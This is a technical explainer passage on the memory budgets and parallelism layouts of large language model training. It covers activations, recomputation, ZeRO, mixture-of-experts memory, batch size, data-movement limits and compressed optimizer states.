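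Other papers give 12 bytes per parameter, though they do not all count the same things. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes for weights, 2 for gradients and 8 for Adam's averages, leaves out the separate full-precision weights, and describes the total as a minimum. By this count a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 GB, compared with 1,120 GB at 16 bytes. A run that keeps its only copy of the weights in BF16 loses small updates to rounding, so 16 bytes is the safer figure for planning a long pretraining run.

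In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count 12 bytes per parameter for a saved checkpoint, the file from which a developer can restart a run. It holds the full-precision weights and Adam's two averages, but not the gradients, because the next step computes new ones. They also count 16 bytes for training, but with 32-bit gradients and no lasting 16-bit copy of the weights.

Some budgets are higher. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, lists 810 GB of weights, 1,620 GB of gradients and 4,860 GB of optimizer state for Meta's Llama 405B. That is 18 bytes per parameter, because the gradients are 32-bit and there is also a 16-bit copy of the weights. The example run's state is 12, 16 or 18 TB depending on what is counted, so comparing two budgets requires checking which items each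 includes.

### Activations

Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the activations of a model like GPT-2 as

12 × layers × width × sequence length × batch size

The formula gives a count of numbers, each of which takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format. For GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, training on 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens gives about 30 billion numbers, or 60 GB.

Activations grow with the amount of text because the backward pass needs the intermediate results for every token separately. The training state does not grow, because all tokens use the same weights and the backward pass adds their contributions into a single gradient for each parameter. A replica can therefore save memory by splitting its share of the batch into micro-batches. It runs the forward and backward passes on one micro-batch at a time, adds up the gradients, and updates the weights after the last one.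 Only one micro-batch's activations have to be in memory at once.

The formula also shows when activations overtake the training state. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so dividing one formula by the other gives

activations per parameter = tokens processed at once / width

At 2 bytes per activation and 16 bytes of state per parameter, activations and parameter state take equal memory when the replica processes 8 × width tokens at once. For GPT-2, that is 12,800 tokens, or between 12 and 13 sequences.

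This estimate leaves out part of the attention calculation. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up everything that each layer of a GPT-style model stores:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the sequence length, b is the micro-batch size, h is the width, and a is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The feed-forward block accounts for 19 of the 34 bytes, attention for 11, and the normalization steps that keep numbers in a workable range for 4.

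The second term comes from the attention tables. Each head scores every token against every other token, producing a table of s² numbers. The program stores the table twice at 2 bytes per entry, before and after dropout, plus a 1-byte record of which entries dropout removed. The total is 5 bytes per entry, so this memory grows with the square of the sequence length. For GPT-3, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, the second term is 80, more than twice the first.

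Korthikanti and colleagues also tested a model with 1 trillion parameters, which had 128 layers, a width of 25,600 and 160 heads. If the example run used that design, one sequence would need this much activation memory:

| Stored activations | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 658 GB | 7.8 TB |
| Everything except the attention tables | 228 GB | 913 GB |
| Only the input to each layer | 13 GB | 54 GB |

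If everything is stored, a sequence four times as long needs about twelve times the memory. Newer attention code such as FlashAttention computes the attention tables in small blocks and never stores them whole. Activation memory then grows roughly in proportion to the sequence length, although the amount of arithmetic for attention still grows with the square of the length.

### Recomputing activations

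The backward pass needs a layer's activations only when it reaches that layer, so a program can keep just the input to each layer and run the layer forward again to recompute the rest. This is called activation recomputation, or checkpointing. For GPT-2 with 32 sequences, the layer inputs take about 5 GB and the one layer in progress takes another 1.3 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the total at about 8 GB, compared with 60 GB without recomputation.

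Recomputing activations requires one extra forward pass, which *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) describes as doubling forward-pass time. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total rises to 8, an increase of one third.

The measured slowdown from recomputation can be somewhat higher. Korthikanti and colleagues found that the forward and backward passes through one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation and 27.2 with it, an increase of 39 percent. Their backward pass already ran communication and arithmetic at the same time, so the extra forward pass was a larger share of the time. Across their training runs the slowdown was 30 to 40 percent, which would stretch a 90-day run to between 117 and 126 days.

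Some activations use a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute, and the attention tables were the best example in 2022. Recomputing only those tables would save 70 percent of GPT-3's activation memory with 2.7 percent more arithmetic. For MT-NLG, it would save 65 percent with 1.6 percent more arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues combined this selective recomputation with a more even division of the remaining activations between accelerators. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 accelerators, utilization was 54.2 percent, compared with 42.1 percent under full recomputation.

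The best choice of what to recompute depends on the sequence length. At 64,000 tokens, attention accounts for up to 72 percent of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3, according to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report. Recomputing attention slowed training by about 16 percent and saved only 9 GB, while recomputing other parts of the model saved about 90 GB with a similar or smaller slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that can make this choice for individual arrays.

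A program can also copy activations to the host computer's memory and fetch them back for the backward pass. NVIDIA found that this cut DeepSeek-V3's peak memory from 169 GB to 151 GB per accelerator and reduced speed by 1.6 percent. The slowdown is small because the accelerator keeps calculating during the copying.

### Buffers and fragmentation

Programs also need temporary space. Accelerators exchange gradients faster in one large message than in many small ones, so some software first copies all the gradients into a single buffer. For GPT-2, a 32-bit buffer takes 6 GB, twice as much as the working weights. Rajbhandari and colleagues instead use a fixed-size buffer, which is large enough for fast communication but does not grow with the model.

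Fragmentation also wastes memory. A program needs one unbroken stretch of memory for each array, so an accelerator with 10 GB free in five separate 2 GB gaps cannot store a 3 GB array. Such gaps appear when the program mixes long-lived and short-lived arrays. With recomputation, for example, it keeps each layer's input for most of the step but discards the results in between almost at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30 percent of it still free. They fixed this by reserving unbroken blocks in advance for the long-lived arrays.

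These losses are hard to predict, but measurements give an idea of the margin to leave. At 16 bytes per parameter, an accelerator with 32 GB should hold the state of a 2-billion-parameter model, but the largest model that Rajbhandari and colleagues could train that way had 1.3 billion. When they divided the optimizer state among 64 accelerators, the calculated limit was 7.6 billion parameters, and the largest model they could train had 6.2 billion. Counting only the training state therefore overestimated the possible model size by about 20 to 50 percent.

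### The full budget

The items for GPT-2, in gigabytes, add up as follows. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens.

| Sequences at once | Training state | Activations, all stored | Activations, recomputed | Gradient buffer | Total, all stored | Total, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 32 | 30 |
| 8 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 45 | 32 |
| 32 | 24 | 60 | 8 | 6 | 90 | 38 |

Recomputation saves almost nothing with one sequence, where the state is three quarters of the total, but it cuts the total by more than half with 32 sequences, where activations are two thirds of it. The totals are slightly too high because the items do not all peak at the same moment. For example, activations are largest at the end of the forward pass, while the gradient buffer fills later. Even so, training GPT-2 with a single sequence would nearly fill a 32 GB accelerator, and Rajbhandari and colleagues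 report that the model could not be trained on one accelerator of that size.

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured a peak of 188 GB when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The training state takes up 128 GB of that, at 16 bytes per parameter. The remaining 60 GB, about a third of the peak, held activations and other items.

### Signs of a wrong budget

If the memory budget is far too small, the run stops with an out-of-memory error, often in the first step. A run that barely fits can still fail later, for instance when free memory becomes fragmented. Moving training state off the accelerator does not rule out these failures. When Yuan and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on one accelerator with 96 GB, existing systems that move state to the host computer still ran out of memory.

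Other runs fit only because the developer has made compromises that slow training. NVIDIA lists needing full recomputation and having to split the model across too many accelerators as signs of a memory shortage. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two machines, each accelerator reached less than 5 percent of its peak speed because the pieces of the model were small and the link between the machines was slow.

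A tiny micro-batch also lowers utilization, since the accelerator does little arithmetic for each byte it moves. In another test by Rajbhandari and colleagues, a 60-billion-parameter model ran on 64 to 400 accelerators, and doubling the number of accelerators more than doubled the speed. Each accelerator held a smaller share of the state, which left room for a larger micro-batch.

Low utilization can also come from slow communication or a host computer that cannot issue instructions fast enough, so developers record how the accelerators spend their time before blaming memory. They can check a memory budget before reserving a cluster. NVIDIA's software can simulate a distributed run on a single accelerator, and the company offers a calculator that estimates how much memory different configurations need.

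### Mixture-of-experts models

The training state of a mixture-of-experts model covers all its parameters, although each token uses only the active ones. The size of the activations depends mainly on the width, the number of layers and the number of experts that process each token, so adding experts increases the state but barely changes the activations.

NVIDIA measured the memory of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, on 256 accelerators:

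| Item | GB per accelerator |
|---|---|
| Working weights and gradients | 36.4 |
| Full-precision weights and Adam's averages | 32.1 |
| Activations | 131.0 |
| Total | 199.5 |

The second row matches the calculated 32.1 GB, which is 12 bytes for each of 685 billion parameters, divided by 256. The first row is more than twice what 6 bytes per parameter would give. In this configuration, accelerators that split the experts each keep a copy of the attention weights, so a memory budget has to include every copy.

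Activations take two thirds of the memory, even though the model has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. NVIDIA reduced them in several ways. Multiplying by each expert's routing weight earlier in the calculation saved 26.3 GB, because the program no longer had to keep the experts' outputs. Recomputing a few operations saved 42.4 GB and added less than 5 percent more arithmetic, and storing some activations in FP8 saved about 16 GB. If these savings add up, the total falls to about 115 GB, which is still too much for an 80 GB accelerator. On H100s, NVIDIA put less of the model on each accelerator and used 1,024 in all.

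Activation memory can also jump during a run when many tokens go to the same expert, because the accelerator holding that expert must store activations for all of them. A memory budget that assumes tokens are spread evenly may be too small.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, its state would take 25.6 TB, 60 percent more than the example run's. But its training compute was about 6 × 4.9×10¹⁰ × 3.3×10¹³ = 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, 8 percent of the example run's. The table compares the example run and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and with Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large.

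| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | State at 16 bytes | State per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run (dense) | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2×10²⁶ | 16 TB | 0.13 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ | 25.6 TB | 2.6 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | 4.5 TB | 1.8 TB |
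| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3×10²⁴ | 6.4 TB | 4.8 TB |

Per unit of compute, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 20 times as much state as the example run, and Trinity Large needs about 36 times as much. Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do about the same arithmetic per token, but Trinity Large has 41 percent more state.

The 16-byte count is too high for these three models because their developers trained most or all of the parameters with Muon, which keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two. If the other formats stay the same, the state takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 TB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

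A later DeepSeek model adds large lookup tables, which have many parameters but need almost no arithmetic. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training the tables with Adam would have substantially increased the optimizer state, so DeepSeek used a method that keeps a single running average for them as well.

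## Dividing a model across many accelerators

One accelerator running at the same speed as in the example run would need about 9,500 years to do the arithmetic, and its 80 GB of memory would hold only 1/200 of the 16 TB training state. Developers therefore divide both the arithmetic and the model among many accelerators. The accelerators must then exchange data that a single large machine would keep in its own memory, and this exchange can take longer than the arithmetic.

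### Four kinds of parallelism

In data parallelism, each replica independently runs the forward and backward passes on different text, and then the replicas average their gradients so that they all make the same update. Each accelerator collects and sums all the replicas' gradients for one slice of the parameters, then the accelerators send each other the finished slices. An accelerator receives about one number per parameter in each of these two stages, or about two per parameter in each training step, however many replicas there are. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives this as the minimum for accelerators that exchange data directly. The traffic does not depend on the amount of text, so a larger batch requires less communication per unit of arithmetic.

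Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. Each accelerator multiplies by its part of a matrix, and the group must combine the partial results before the next calculation. Rajbhandari and colleagues count two of these exchanges per layer in the forward pass of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, two in the backward pass, and two more if the program recomputes activations. With recomputation, each accelerator receives about 12 × width numbers per token in every layer. This traffic grows with the amount of text, so developers usually confine tensor parallelism to accelerators that share fast links.

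Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a different set of layers. An accelerator passes the output of its last layer to the next accelerator, and gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. There is little traffic, but accelerators sit idle while they wait for work to reach them. If the model has p stages and the replica splits its text into m micro-batches, a pass takes m + p − 1 turns and each stage works for only m of them:

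idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 8 stages, the idle share is 88 percent for one micro-batch, 47 percent for 8 and 11 percent for 56.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It places different experts on different accelerators, so in every layer each token's list of numbers has to travel to its experts, and the results have to travel back. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, each accelerator sends about

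T × K × h × (P − 1)/P

numbers in one direction, where T is the number of tokens it starts with, K is the number of experts per token, h is the width and P is the number of accelerators that share the experts. The volume stops growing once P is large, but more of it then has to cross the links between machines, which are about ten times slower than those inside a machine.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this list of methods is complete because a single matrix multiplication can be split only along the tokens or along the two dimensions of the weight matrix. Any further division has to give accelerators different multiplications, which means different layers or experts. Some developers also split one long sequence among accelerators, which works like data parallelism but requires extra communication for attention.

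Large runs combine several of these methods. The traffic from each method grows with the number of parts it creates, while the number of accelerators is the product of these numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 accelerators. Within one matrix multiplication, traffic is lowest when each accelerator's piece is about the same size in all three dimensions. A piece measuring 100 × 1,000 × 10,000 takes as much arithmetic as one measuring 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 but causes 3.7 times as much traffic.

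### ZeRO's three stages

In plain data parallelism, every device holds a full copy of the training state. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), which removes the duplicates in three stages. The table gives the memory per device, at 16 bytes of state per parameter, for a model with Ψ parameters on n data-parallel devices and for 7.5 billion parameters on 64 devices.

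| Method | What the devices divide | Bytes per device | Example | Numbers received per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Nothing | 16Ψ | 120 GB | 2Ψ |
| ZeRO stage 1 | Optimizer state | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/n | 31.4 GB | 2Ψ |
| ZeRO stage 2 | Optimizer state and gradients | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/n | 16.6 GB | 2Ψ |
| ZeRO stage 3 | Optimizer state, gradients and working weights | 16Ψ/n | 1.9 GB | 3Ψ |

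Stage 1 needs no extra communication because it runs the optimizer between the two halves of the gradient exchange. After the first half, each device has the complete gradient for its own slice of the parameters. It updates only that slice, so it needs only that slice's optimizer state. In the second half, the devices send each other updated weights instead of gradients.

Stage 2 also reduces the memory used for gradients. As soon as the backward pass finishes computing a group of gradients, the devices send them to the device that will use them and delete their own copies.

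In stage 3, a device permanently stores only its own slice of the weights. It receives each layer's weights just before it needs them and deletes them afterward, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. The gradient exchange adds a third transfer, so traffic rises by half. PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, offers a version of this method called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

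Only stage 3 removes the lower limit on memory per device. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 4 TB on each device under stage 1 and 2 TB under stage 2, however many devices share the state. Under stage 3, it needs 15.6 GB on each device when 1,024 devices share the state.

Some papers count the numbers stored rather than the bytes they take up, which changes the apparent savings. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts four numbers per parameter: the weight, the gradient and Adam's two averages. By that count, stage 1 saves at most half of the state. The saving is up to three quarters when counted in bytes and including a full-precision copy of the weights. The paper also notes that stage 3 needs temporary buffers for incoming weights.

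### ZeRO on 400 accelerators

Rajbhandari and colleagues tested stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO on 400 NVIDIA V100 accelerators in 25 machines. For the largest models, they combined ZeRO with tensor parallelism across the 16 accelerators in each machine. They trained models with up to 170 billion parameters, more than eight times as large as Megatron-LM could train efficiently without ZeRO. For models with 8 to 100 billion parameters, the cluster sustained about 1.5×10¹⁶ FLOP per second, over 30 percent of its peak and up to ten times the speed of Megatron-LM alone.

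Most of that speedup came from avoiding slow links and tiny batches. To fit a 100-billion-parameter model without ZeRO, the team had to split each replica across 128 accelerators in several machines. Bandwidth was 300 GB per second within a machine but 12.5 GB per second between machines, and the whole cluster could process only 6 sequences per step. With ZeRO, each replica fitted into one machine and the cluster processed 800 sequences per step. Stage 2 was important here, and in another test, adding it to stage 1 raised the largest model that fitted from 60 to 140 billion parameters.

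ZeRO also let the team train a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 accelerators without tensor parallelism, which requires changes to the model's code. Plain data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters.

The team had not yet built stage 3, so it could only calculate that a trillion-parameter model would fit on about 1,000 accelerators. It estimated the training time from BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million parameters that took 67 minutes to train on 1,024 accelerators. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much arithmetic for the same text, which would take about 140 days. Because a larger model would also need more text and longer sequences, the team expected training to take over a year. That estimate was optimistic by today's scaling laws. The example run would take more than nine years on 1,024 of its accelerators, although its training state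 would fill only a fifth of their memory.

### A layout for the example run

The example run needs about 38,600 accelerators to finish in 90 days. ZeRO stage 3 alone would let the model fit easily, with about 0.4 GB of training state on each accelerator, but each accelerator would need to receive 3 trillion numbers (6 TB) per step. According to InfoQ (2025), each machine in the cluster that trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has eight accelerators and eight 400-gigabit network links, or about 50 GB per second for each accelerator. Receiving 6 TB at that speed would take two minutes, while the arithmetic for a batch of 4 million tokens takes about 1.6 seconds.

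A better layout splits the model among the accelerators of a replica and uses ZeRO stage 1 across replicas. The working weights and gradients take 4 TB, which would completely fill 50 accelerators, so a replica needs more than 50 to leave room for activations. With 256 per replica, there are about 150 replicas, and each accelerator holds 15.6 GB of weights and gradients. The optimizer state for those parameters would take another 47 GB per accelerator, but stage 1 spreads it over the 150 replicas, leaving about 0.3 GB on each accelerator.

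The size of the replica also determines the gradient traffic. Each accelerator exchanges gradients only for the parameters it holds, and receives two 16-bit numbers, or 4 bytes, for each one. The weights and gradients it stores also take 4 bytes per parameter, so one column of the table gives both the traffic and the storage. The last column assumes a bandwidth of 50 GB per second.

| Accelerators per replica | Replicas | Weights and gradients held, and gradient traffic per step | Time for gradient traffic |
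|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 600 | 62.5 GB | 1.25 s |
| 256 | 150 | 15.6 GB | 0.31 s |
| 1,024 | 38 | 3.9 GB | 0.08 s |

Larger replicas need less memory and exchange fewer gradients, but they have more traffic inside the replica. Suppose that the model has 128 layers and a width of 25,600, like the trillion-parameter design that Korthikanti's team tested, and that each replica uses 8-way tensor and 32-way pipeline parallelism. Each accelerator then works on 4 layers. With a batch of 4 million tokens, a replica processes about 26,700 tokens per step, so the traffic from tensor parallelism for each accelerator is

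12 × 25,600 × 4 layers × 26,700 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 66 GB

Splitting the model lets training run within the 80 GB memory limit, but each accelerator must move 66 GB more data in every step, four times the gradient traffic. This takes about 0.15 seconds over NVLink, which carries about 450 GB per second in each direction on an H100, but 1.3 seconds over the links between machines. An accelerator with enough memory for the whole model would have none of this extra traffic.

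Programs can avoid some of the delay from communication by sending data while the accelerator calculates, as long as it has work that doesn't depend on that data. Tensor parallelism allows little of this overlap because the next calculation needs the result of the exchange.

### Batch size

The model would have to be split even if it fitted in one accelerator's memory, because the batch size limits the number of useful replicas. Dividing a batch of 4 million tokens among the run's 38,600 accelerators would give each only about 100 tokens, far less than one sequence.

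A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient. While noise is the main problem, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps, so twice as many replicas finish the run in about half the time. Above a threshold called the critical batch size, the estimate is already close to the true gradient, so a larger batch saves few steps and the extra arithmetic is mostly wasted.

The critical batch size grows as models improve. Epoch AI cites 2018 work by McCandlish and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the excess loss. Under the Chinchilla law, it then grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters. Epoch AI also cites a steeper 2024 formula by Zhang and colleagues, B = 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. This gives about 32 million tokens per batch for the example run's 20 trillion tokens. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B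 used batches of 4 million tokens.

Some recent runs use even larger batches. *Dion3* (2026), a paper about making the Muon optimizer faster, gives Kimi K2's batch as 67 million tokens. The table compares the three batch sizes for the example run, which uses 150 replicas, 32 pipeline stages and micro-batches of one 2,048-token sequence.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Arithmetic per step | Gradient traffic compared with arithmetic | Idle share of pipeline |
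|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 5 million | 1.6 s | 20% | 70% |
| 32 million | 625,000 | 12 s | 2.5% | 23% |
| 67 million | 300,000 | 26 s | 1.2% | 12% |

With the smallest batch, a replica has only 13 sequences to fill 32 pipeline stages. The accelerators would work at most 30 percent of the time, so they could not reach the 40 percent of peak speed that the example run assumes. A larger batch solves this, but if it exceeds the critical batch size, the run needs more than 20 trillion tokens to reach the same loss.

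### Recent mixture-of-experts layouts

Kimi K2 used a layout close to the one above. *Dion3* describes groups of 256 accelerators, with 16 pipeline stages and experts split 16 ways within each stage. InfoQ reports that K2 could train on any multiple of 32 machines, and 32 machines with eight accelerators each make one such group. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the K2 report, adds that Moonshot used ZeRO stage 1 across the groups. K2 has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights and gradients would average about 17 GB per accelerator.

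Mixture-of-experts models are harder to divide than dense ones because each token needs little arithmetic. Splitting the matrices of small experts makes the pieces even smaller, so NVIDIA recommends keeping each expert whole. Attention layers use all their weights for every token and benefit from being divided differently. NVIDIA's software therefore lets the same accelerators use one layout for attention and another for experts, a technique NVIDIA calls Parallel Folding.

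If developers do not optimize expert parallelism, exchanging tokens can take most of the training time. NVIDIA found that it took up to 60 percent in designs like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several machines. Matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the time for the dense Llama 405B but less than 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. After optimization, DeepSeek-V3 trained at 1.05×10¹⁵ FLOP per second on each GB200 accelerator and 1.23×10¹⁵ on each GB300, about 2.6 and 3.1 times the speed assumed for the example run.

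Developers also design models to suit their layouts. The team behind A.X K2 chose 256 experts partly because the number divides evenly among accelerators, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report*. DeepSeek overlapped the arithmetic, communication and memory access of its expert layers in a single program. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company also removed DeepSeek-V3's limit on how many machines a token's experts could be on, and redesigned the layout to keep training efficient.

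The optimizer can also add traffic between accelerators. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 use Muon, which needs a whole weight matrix at once, whereas Adam updates each number separately. If ZeRO or FSDP has divided a matrix among several accelerators, the accelerators have to reassemble it at every step. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one solution, in which one accelerator per matrix gathers the pieces of Muon's running average, does the calculation and returns the results. The accelerators stagger this work so that one matrix is in transit while they calculate with another. *Dion3* estimates that Muon's extra calculation took about 2 percent of training time for Kimi K2, assuming 2,048 H100s at 40 percent utilization, and 17 percent in a different setup.

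Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At a combined 4 bytes per parameter, its weights and gradients would take about 11 TB, enough to fill 140 accelerators with 80 GB each. According to Tim Rots, who independently implemented K3 from Moonshot's paper, the paper's methods include a form of ZeRO stage 2 that keeps the divided gradients in the host computers' memory.

K3 sends each token to 16 experts, twice as many as K2, but this does not double the traffic because the model first compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K2 sent 8 × 7,168 numbers per token in each layer and K3 sends 16 × 3,584, which is the same amount. K3's software also sends a token only once when two of the token's experts are on the same accelerator.

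K3's developers also had to deal with uneven routing. If many tokens are routed to the same expert, the accelerator that holds it becomes the slowest, and all the others have to wait. *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the library that Moonshot wrote for K3, solves this by copying busy experts to less busy accelerators for one step, so that every accelerator processes exactly the same number of tokens. In tests on eight accelerators, the training time per step stayed flat however uneven the routing was. DeepSeek's comparable library slowed down as the imbalance grew and eventually ran out of memory.

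The copies also take up memory. During training, each accelerator needs as many spare slots for them as it has experts of its own in one layer, though all layers share these slots. For a layer shaped like A.X K2's, with 256 experts spread over eight accelerators, the slots would take about 2.8 GB for weights and 5.6 GB for gradients. In return, the buffer for incoming tokens can have a fixed size. According to codepointer, DeepSeek's library has to leave room for every token going to the same accelerator, which would make the buffer eight times as large in this example.

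### The data-movement limit

Communication between accelerators becomes a bigger problem as training runs grow. Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much compute, and therefore a hundred times as many accelerators to finish in the same time. If the batch grows as the cube root of the model size, the arithmetic in one step grows only about 22-fold. Each accelerator then does about a fifth as much arithmetic per step, on smaller pieces of each matrix, and spends a larger share of its time exchanging data with other accelerators and reading its own memory.

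Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated when this would start to waste hardware. A direct test would need millions of GPUs, so they wrote equations for the traffic and delays of each kind of parallelism and used a program to search for the best layout at each size. They found that utilization begins to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run. Epoch AI's article about the paper gives the threshold as 2×10²⁸ FLOP, or a dense model with about 15 trillion parameters. The example run uses less than a hundredth of that compute.

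They also found a hard limit set by latency, the delay before any data arrives, which does not depend on bandwidth. If accelerators have to synchronize after each matrix multiplication, a training step takes at least 4 × layers × latency. With a latency of 9 microseconds and 128 layers, the minimum is about 5 milliseconds, a tiny part of a step in the example run. But larger models trained at 20 tokens per parameter need more steps in the same 90 days, so each step has to be shorter. With 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding accelerators would not raise this limit.

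The estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP is for accelerators like the H100. It ignores the traffic from attention and assumes that tokens spread evenly among experts, so real runs could lose efficiency earlier. However, its assumption about batch size probably makes it too low. With Zhang's formula, the decline starts at about 3×10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times higher. Kimi K2's batch was more than twice what that formula gives for the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports, which suggests that large batches are practical. Moonshot may have accepted some wasted compute in exchange for a faster run, though, so the batch could still have been above the critical size.

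Newer accelerators do not necessarily raise the limit. Epoch AI found that the H100 reaches it at a smaller scale than the older A100, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and link speed. Rubin continues this trend in FP8, with arithmetic speed increasing more since the H100 than memory or NVLink bandwidth.

The larger change is in how many accelerators share fast links. H100 machines connect 8 accelerators by NVLink, and NVIDIA's newer systems connect 72. A group of 72 Rubin accelerators has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for the example run's whole training state, so traffic inside a replica would not have to cross slower links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that faster connections between machines, of a kind already on sale in 2024, could move the start of the decline to about 10³⁰ FLOP. They expected better connections to allow at most a hundredfold increase in total,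 and thought any further growth would have to come from larger batches or from models with fewer, wider layers.

In 2024, the largest training run had used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP and compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2×10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests slower growth at one leading developer, though others may have trained larger models.

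## Reducing the memory taken by optimizer states and weights

ZeRO spreads the training state over more accelerators but leaves its total size at about 16 bytes per parameter. Most methods that reduce this total target Adam's two averages, which take up half of it, and they usually lead to a higher loss, slower steps or both.

### Adafactor

When Kaplan and colleagues switched to Adafactor for their models above 1 billion parameters, they gave up Adam's separate average of the squared gradient for every weight. Adafactor keeps one average for each row of a weight matrix and one for each column. If Rᵢ is the running average of the mean squared gradient in row i, Cⱼ is the same for column j, and R̄ is the mean of the row averages, the estimate for a single weight is

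Vᵢⱼ = Rᵢ × Cⱼ / R̄

Suppose the squared gradients in a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and 4 in the top row and 2 and 8 in the bottom row. The row means are 2.5 and 5, the column means are 1.5 and 6, and the overall mean is 3.75. The estimate for the top left weight is 2.5 × 1.5 / 3.75 = 1, which is exact. The estimates are exact whenever the rows are multiples of each other. If the bottom row were 8 and 2, the estimate for the top left weight would be 3, although the true value would still be 1.

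Adafactor cuts the memory for the average of the squared gradient from 64 MB to 32 KB for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, according to Malik's *Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (2026). This reduces the full training state from 16 to 12 bytes per parameter, or to 8 if Adafactor also drops the average of the gradient.

Dropping the average of the gradient hurts model quality the most. Malik trained a mixture-of-experts model with 6.8 billion parameters on 82 million tokens with several optimizers. After tuning the learning rates, Adafactor without this average reached a perplexity of 139.7, compared with 118.5 for AdamW. An optimizer that combined row and column averages with an ordinary average of the gradient reached 108.3, so the row and column estimates did no visible harm in this short test.

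### Storing the averages in 8 bits

Another approach keeps both of Adam's averages but stores each number in 1 byte instead of 4. The program splits the numbers into small groups, divides each number by the largest value in its group, and rounds the results to values that fit in 8 bits. It stores each group's largest value so that it can undo the division later.

Simple rounding loses small numbers, because a group usually contains a few large values and many small ones. Squaring the gradients makes this worse. If one gradient in a group is 100 times another, its square is 10,000 times larger, and on a scale of 0 to 255 the smaller square rounds to zero. FlashOptim, a set of modified optimizers by Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, avoids this by taking the square root before rounding. The smaller value is then 1/100 of the larger one and rounds to 3 out of 255. When they left this step out,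 pretraining a small model diverged.

FlashOptim also avoids storing a separate full-precision copy of the weights. It keeps the 16-bit weight and adds one byte that records the rounding error. For a weight of 1.001, the nearest BF16 number is 1. The error of 0.001 is about 26 percent of the largest possible rounding error near 1, so the program stores 33, which is about 26 percent of 127. From this it can recover 1.00102. The 16-bit weight and the extra byte together give about 24 bits of precision.

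FlashOptim needs 7 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 1 for its correction, 2 for the gradient and 1 for each average. If the program updates each layer as soon as it has computed that layer's gradient, it never has to store all the gradients at once, and the total falls to 5 bytes. This does not work when a replica adds up gradients over several micro-batches.

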